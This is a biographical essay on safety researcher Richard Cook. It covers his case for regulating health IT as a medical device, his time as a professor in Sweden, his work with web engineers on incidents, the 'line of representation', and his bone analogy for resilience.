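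The US legal definition of a medical device covers almost any article, or component of one, intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Cook argued that electronic records obviously qualify, because doctors use them to read a particular patient's results and enter that patient's treatment. He contrasted them with an electronic textbook, which contains nothing about the individual patient. The law sorts devices by risk. Tongue depressors are in Class I and hearing aids in Class II. Class III is for devices that sustain life, are of substantial importance in preventing harm, or carry an unreasonable risk. Cook's examples of Class III devices were external defibrillators and HIV tests. Manufacturers usually have to prove that a Class III device is safe and effective before selling it.

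His main argument for putting health IT in Class III relied on its promoters' own claim that it prevented clinicians' errors, a primary reason the government had committed $32 billion to it in 2009. If they were right, health IT was of substantial importance in preventing harm, which was the central criterion for Class III. It was also more pervasive than any other device. Most devices affect a few hundred or a few thousand patients, but health IT was on its way to affecting everyone in the country.

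Cook's remaining reason was that health IT had already hurt people. He wrote that at least a few Americans had died or been maimed because of it, and that nobody knew the real number because nobody had looked systematically. Device manufacturers had to report injuries connected with their products, but health IT vendors did not. Vendors could also write "gag clauses" into contracts to stop customers from discussing problems openly.

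His example was an ultrasound report in an electronic record. The report appeared to show a blighted ovum, a pregnancy in which no embryo develops, and a few days later doctors performed a dilation and curettage, a procedure that empties the uterus. Four weeks later the patient came to the emergency room with abdominal pain, and a new scan showed she was still pregnant, at 21 weeks. Five weeks after that, she delivered a damaged fetus. The first scan was several weeks older than the record that contained it. Someone or something had copied the report forward, and the doctors read it as current.

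Nothing in this case had crashed, and Cook thought such cases more typical than outages. He also found it absurd that the owners of a failed system always announce that no patient was harmed. If that is true, he wrote, "the case for health IT must be weak indeed". This is a poor argument, as his own research on gaps suggests another explanation. A useful system can fail for an hour without hurting anyone because staff notice that the computers are down, fetch paper and telephone the laboratory.

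Cook's legal argument also omits a condition in the statute. A device belongs in Class III only if there is too little information to show that the lighter rules for the other classes would make it reasonably safe. He did concede that health IT might need a class of its own, and that the FDA would need more money and new methods. The humidifier study supports him on the need for new methods, since a reviewer with a checklist would probably miss a report that appears under the wrong date.

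Cook's own evidence supports his case least on the question of reporting. The FDA already regulated the pump manufacturer, yet the manufacturer's report contained almost nothing an investigator could use. A vendor could easily have filed a similar report about the ultrasound, stating that the software had copied the text as designed and the doctor had overlooked the date. Cook knew that classification alone would not make health IT safe. He wrote that it would expose the problems, and that these accidents took "substantial forensic skill" to detect and describe.

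### What the panel and Congress did

The panel preferred to wait, and recommended that the health secretary publish a yearly report on the safety of health IT and turn to the FDA only if progress was too slow. Meanwhile, the FDA would prepare rules in case they were needed. Gail Warden, who chaired the panel, objected that Cook's approach could hold back innovation. The objection is partly right for software, because vendors revise it constantly, and if changes need the regulator's approval, a correction to the copying function may be delayed too.

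Cook and the panel were closer than his colleagues' account suggests. His colleagues call the panel's position weak and write that he stood almost alone against it, and that this did him some personal harm. But the panel also wanted vendors to report deaths and serious injuries, and it asked for an independent federal body to investigate them. Given what Cook had learned from the pumps, skilled investigators might have achieved more than a stricter device class.

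Congress went against Cook's position in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which removed most electronic patient records from the legal definition of a medical device, provided that they belong to a certified system and do not interpret or analyze the data to diagnose or treat the patient. A record that only displays an old ultrasound report in the wrong place would generally fall outside the FDA's authority. The act did preserve the agency's authority over software that meets the criteria for Class III, so Cook's argument could in principle still apply to a particular product. The act was closer to Cook's position on gag clauses, prohibiting vendors of certified systems from restricting what customers say about usability, security and their experience with the software.

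## Why did he move to Sweden, and then to software?

In late 2011, the year he served on the health IT panel, Cook accepted a post at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm as Sweden's first professor of patient safety. He went there to study hospitals, but within four years he had returned to Ohio State and was studying how engineers keep websites running.

### Sweden's first professor of patient safety

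Läkartidningen (2011) reported that the appointment came a year after applications closed and that its formal subject was systems safety in care organizations. Cook started in April 2012. He told Läkartidningen that an engineering school was a natural place for the post because modern thinking about safety came more from engineering than from medicine. In KTH's announcement, he called the school "an ideal laboratory" because it worked closely with the Karolinska Institute and its hospital.

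His colleagues write that he also hoped Swedish health care would be more willing to investigate near misses and act on the results. He had some grounds for this, since a law in force since 2011 had abolished formal warnings and reprimands for clinicians and emphasized prevention. But Synnöve Ödegård, who headed patient safety at KTH, said that national databases already held hundreds of thousands of reported events and that nobody was analyzing them enough.

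Cook planned to continue his research on gaps in patients' care. One of his first projects was to be about how nurses resume a medication round after interrupting it for something more urgent. An observer on the ward can see when the round stops and how the nurse finds the right place again, so the problem was well chosen. The project does not appear to have led to a published paper, and his colleagues' account names no other study from these years.

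His teaching is better documented. Lund University's *Our learning laboratory visited by Professor Richard Cook* (2014) describes a full day in January 2014 when he taught new students the history of human factors research and discussed incident reporting and safety culture.

Accounts differ on whether he treated patients in Sweden. In the 2012 interview he said he would work one or two days a week as an anesthesiologist, probably at Karolinska's hospital in Huddinge, once the formalities were complete. He thought it would be idiotic to comment on Swedish health care without taking part in it. His colleagues at Adaptive Capacity Labs write that he "paused" his clinical practice in 2012 and resumed it part-time after returning to Ohio State. His colleagues are probably right, since the interview describes only a plan. A joking biography, University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Richard Cook*,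 says he "failed to learn Swedish" and mentions clinical work only in Chicago and Ohio.

He had expected to stay for several years. According to DevOpsDays, he left the chair in June 2015, after a little over three years, and became professor emeritus.

### How web engineers found him

Software engineers had discovered Cook before he left Chicago. John Allspaw, who worked in web operations, was one of the people behind DevOps, a movement that brought programmers together with the staff who keep their software running. He wrote a blog post recommending *How Complex Systems Fail* as required reading for the industry. The post probably dates from late 2009, since a reader's comment on it calls Malcolm Gladwell's *What the Dog Saw* a new book.

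Allspaw wasn't sure Cook had ever thought of websites, but found that almost everything in the treatise applied to them. He agreed that change brings new kinds of failure, but warned that operations staff often used this as a reason to refuse changes, when they should be helping developers make each one less risky. His favorite point was the last, that people need experience with failure to run a system without failures. He was more hesitant about Cook's attack on root causes. He still saw some value in "5 Whys", the method of asking why repeatedly until reaching an underlying cause, but later added a note to the post saying that he no longer did.

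In 2010 Allspaw and Jesse Robbins reprinted the treatise in their book *Web Operations*. Two years later, soon after starting at KTH, Cook gave a talk with the same title at Velocity, a conference for web engineers that Allspaw helped organize. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *In Memoriam* (2022) names this talk as one of his most notable contributions. High Scalability's *Designing for Resiliency will be so 2013* suggests learning about resilience as a New Year's resolution and directs readers to Cook.

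Web companies were a good place to try out his ideas. A large site needs attention several times a week, sometimes several times a day, and its computers keep detailed records of what happened. Cook had once needed a homemade apparatus to see inside an infusion pump, but the engineers at these companies could read the code. They were also seldom responsible for an injury, although a long outage could cost a great deal of money.

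### The STELLA workshop

Around 2015 Woods was planning a research partnership with Allspaw and other DevOps leaders. He invited Cook back to Ohio State, where Cook became a research scientist in the Department of Integrated Systems Engineering. The partnership was called SNAFUcatchers ("snafu" is American military slang for the usual mess). Its members were Woods's group, the online marketplace Etsy, the technology company IBM and the stock exchange IEX.

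The consortium's first major product was SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* (2017), a report on a workshop in New York in March 2017. Before the workshop, the researchers spent weeks at the companies watching engineers work. About twenty people attended, and the storm kept many of them in town for an extra day. Each company presented one incident it had chosen, and the others questioned its engineers. In all three incidents, the engineers had prevented a full outage. Participants were promised anonymity, so the report does not identify which company had which problem.

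One incident began when engineers tried to set up a test server. The installation failed because the stored version of Apache, the program that delivers web pages, did not work with a new application. The engineers changed the automated instructions to install the newest version on that server. By default, the change applied to every server, and several hundred working ones began to install a version of Apache that would not start.

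The servers updated in stages, ten minutes apart, so the site failed gradually. The engineers had to work out how many machines the site could run without while they looked for the cause. They had also lost some of their monitoring tools, which ran on Apache too. They restarted the servers, but needed several hours to clear up all the effects. Meanwhile, the site ran on a handful of servers that still had the old version because their update mechanism happened to be broken.

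In another incident, the service that hundreds of teams at one company used to build and test software stopped responding. Engineers deleted stalled machines and restarted the service, but the trouble returned. They began to suspect a message queue that an outside provider ran for them. The provider said the queue was healthy, but they moved to a new one anyway, and the service recovered. They normally made such changes through the service that had failed, so they had to use a backup method they had prepared.

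The report calls this kind of circular dependence a "strange loop", and all three incidents had one. It also found that each incident came from several latent failures that had existed for weeks or months before a minor event set them off. It concluded that there was no root cause. This agrees with Cook's treatise, which the report cites, but it is weak independent support because the companies picked the cases, all of which ended well, and researchers who already held this view led the discussion.

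One participant proposed the term "dark debt" for such hidden weaknesses. Programmers already spoke of technical debt, the future work they create by taking shortcuts in the code. They know about it when they take it on, and can remove it by rewriting the code. Dark debt lies in the interactions between distant parts of a system, and nobody knows about it until something goes wrong. The report lists ten well-known failures that fit the pattern, including those at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 and Delta Air Lines in 2016.

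SNAFUcatchers conclude that no specific countermeasure exists. They may be right, but a general one can still help. The company with the Apache problem had staggered its updates so that hundreds of servers would not all add load at once. This also slowed the spread of a fault nobody knew about, which gave the engineers time to act.

The workshop also examined postmortems, the meetings in which companies review an incident. These usually lasted about an hour and concentrated on technical details. They rarely dealt with blunt-end matters such as staffing, management or the pressure to release software quickly. After a very costly failure, some were little more than staged events. Many companies called their reviews "blameless", but the report distinguishes blame (attributing a bad outcome to someone) from sanctions (penalties). Most of these companies had at best given up sanctions, and only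 for some kinds of incident.

The report's suggested citation names only Woods, so it is hard to say how much of the report is Cook's. But Woods and Cook previewed it together at Velocity in New York that October, in *Above the line, below the line* (2017), and Cook later wrote the best-known account of its central idea.

### The line of representation

That account is *Above the Line, Below the Line*, an article from the winter of 2019–20. Cook begins by asking how long a web company's systems would keep working if everyone stopped looking after them. SNAFUcatchers had already estimated, without giving data, that many would fail within days, most within weeks and all within a year.

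The third incident from the workshop illustrates his argument well. A normally reliable system of several servers was taking extremely long to start. Even listing some files on the main server took minutes. Engineers found nothing unusual on any of the servers, and the network seemed fine. They switched to a backup server, which worked at first but then slowed down too. They began to prepare for a major outage.

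The cause was a different program, Logstash, which collected the servers' log messages. It had almost stopped accepting them, so messages backed up on the main server. That server also ran a program that recorded every command the engineers typed, for auditors and for incident reviews. Each command had to wait while this program tried to write to the blocked log. The engineers shut down Logstash, and the system started.

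Cook would draw a horizontal line through this scene. He would put the servers, Logstash, the network and all the other software and hardware below it, and the engineers, their managers and the company's procedures above it. He calls this the line of representation, and it consists of the screens, keyboards and other devices that connect the two sides.

Nobody can see or touch anything below the line. The engineers couldn't see the blocked log, so they inferred from a slow response on a screen that something was wrong with the server.

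Such inferences depend on a mental model, a person's idea of what the system contains and how it works. In this case, the engineers did not consider until late that a program receiving messages could hold up the server that sent them. Better engineers could have missed it too, because no one can have a complete and current model of a system this large. Parts of it would change before anyone had learned it all. People therefore have to combine what they know, and they learn from each incident where their models are wrong.

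Cook concludes that the resilience of such a system comes mainly from the people above the line, who constantly correct their models and act on them. He adds that the people and the technology form one system, as the Logstash incident shows. The company had decided to record commands so that people could learn from incidents, but this made the incident worse because the engineers created more log entries as they investigated.

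The line also exists outside software, since the operators at Three Mile Island worked through instruments too. But Cook thought the people above it were different in software, because engineers have often built the system they are repairing and can inspect its insides, which nurses and pilots cannot do.

His conclusion about resilience is a little too strong. Queues and backup machines below the line handle many problems without anyone's help, and it was pure luck that broken updaters saved the Apache site. His claim holds best for surprises that exhaust these automatic defenses. He also saw no sign that people were becoming less important to this work, but he was describing 2019, before AI systems could do much of the programming and repair he had in mind.

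Cook also wrote that collections of incidents over time are rarely useful, because constant change moves where the next failure will occur. SNAFUcatchers had taken nearly the opposite view, regretting that companies seldom compared their incidents and quoting a participant's joke that the library of reports was a "write-only memory".

A later project, a public database of nearly 2,000 incident reports from 660 organizations, supports SNAFUcatchers. USENIX's *SREcon22 Americas Conference Program* (2022) includes a talk in which Courtney Nash used the database to argue that the average time a company takes to resolve incidents is an unreliable measure, and that root cause analysis can make people less willing to admit mistakes. Such a collection can be used to test how companies study failures, though it may not predict the next one.

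### Bone

In 2019 Cook began giving a talk that used bone to explain resilience. He gave versions of it to safety researchers, health care specialists and software engineers. In Adaptive Capacity Labs' *the resilience of bone and resilience engineering* (2020), a colleague calls it one of the clearest talks on the subject he had come across. In the slides of a later version, *The Bone Talk* (2020), Cook insists that bone is the "archetype" of resilience, its original example, rather than a model or metaphor for it.

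The body constantly rebuilds bone, even though bone looks inert. Some cells dissolve old bone while others lay down new bone, replacing an adult's skeleton about every ten years. New bone forms along lines of strain in the skeleton, so regular loads strengthen it where it needs strength. The process depends on complex chemical signals between cells, organs and the rest of the body, with no central controller. It uses energy all the time and declines with age, and disease can disrupt it. When a bone breaks, the body repairs it largely by extending the same process.

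Cook then asks what a doctor adds. One answer, recorded in an Egyptian papyrus from about 1600 BCE, is that the doctor lines up the broken ends of the bone and holds them still while the bone heals itself. This works even if the doctor doesn't know how bone heals, but it depends on the bone's existing ability to heal. Cook considers this resilience engineering.

The other answer was then only about five years old. Researchers had learned enough about the signals to develop drugs that alter the balance between building and dissolving bone. Cook cites a trial of one such drug, abaloparatide, for osteoporosis, a disease that makes bones fragile. New spinal fractures occurred in 0.5 percent of patients who took it and 5.6 percent of those who took a placebo. This kind of resilience engineering acts on the mechanism itself, so it requires deeper understanding, and Cook warns that it creates new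 kinds of hazard.

He complained that the software industry used "resilience" as a grander word for reliability. He told the engineers that the industry's real resilience was above the line, in people. On this view, a company cannot install resilience, but it can support what its staff already do, much as a splint supports a healing bone. Managers at the STELLA companies did something like this when they saw that their engineers were busy and left them alone.

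The comparison is less convincing for events that nobody planned for, which are the main concern of resilience engineering. Bone that grows along lines of strain prepares the body for more of the same strain. Healing a fracture is a better parallel, but the body does that with a repair process that evolved for fractures. It is also unclear what would correspond to the drug. Cook pointed to a forthcoming paper he had written with Beth Long about how groups share their capacity to adapt when they respond to incidents. He presented this as a case of resilience engineering, but one case is much weaker evidence than the kind of trial he cited for the drug.

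### Adaptive Capacity Labs

Cook put these ideas into practice at Adaptive Capacity Labs, a consultancy he founded with Allspaw and Woods in 2017. By the firm's account, Cook and Allspaw started the business with some help from Woods. Allspaw had run large websites, including as Etsy's chief technology officer, and Cook had researched accidents for three decades. The firm describes itself as a research and development company that helps organizations dependent on technology capture what they learn. It also assesses how well an organization can learn. Cook's colleagues call the firm successful and write that some of its clients are famous, but they do not name the clients or describe any results.

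On the podcast Resilience in Action, Allspaw explained that the name refers to an ability to adapt that is always present, whether or not a company has paid attention to it. He quoted Cook's phrase "the resilience is coming from inside the house", which adapts a horror-film line.

In March 2022 Cook and Allspaw spoke at SREcon, a conference for engineers who keep large sites reliable, about tools for people "above the line", meaning the engineers rather than the software they run. Engineers had many programs that showed what their computers were doing, but very few that helped them keep track of what their colleagues were doing during an incident. This mattered because, as STELLA had shown, everyone who joins the response to an incident needs an explanation from someone already busy with it.

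Cook died at home on August 31, 2022, aged 69. SRE Weekly, a newsletter for site reliability engineers, called him "a giant in our field" and featured the treatise he had written for hospitals in 1998.
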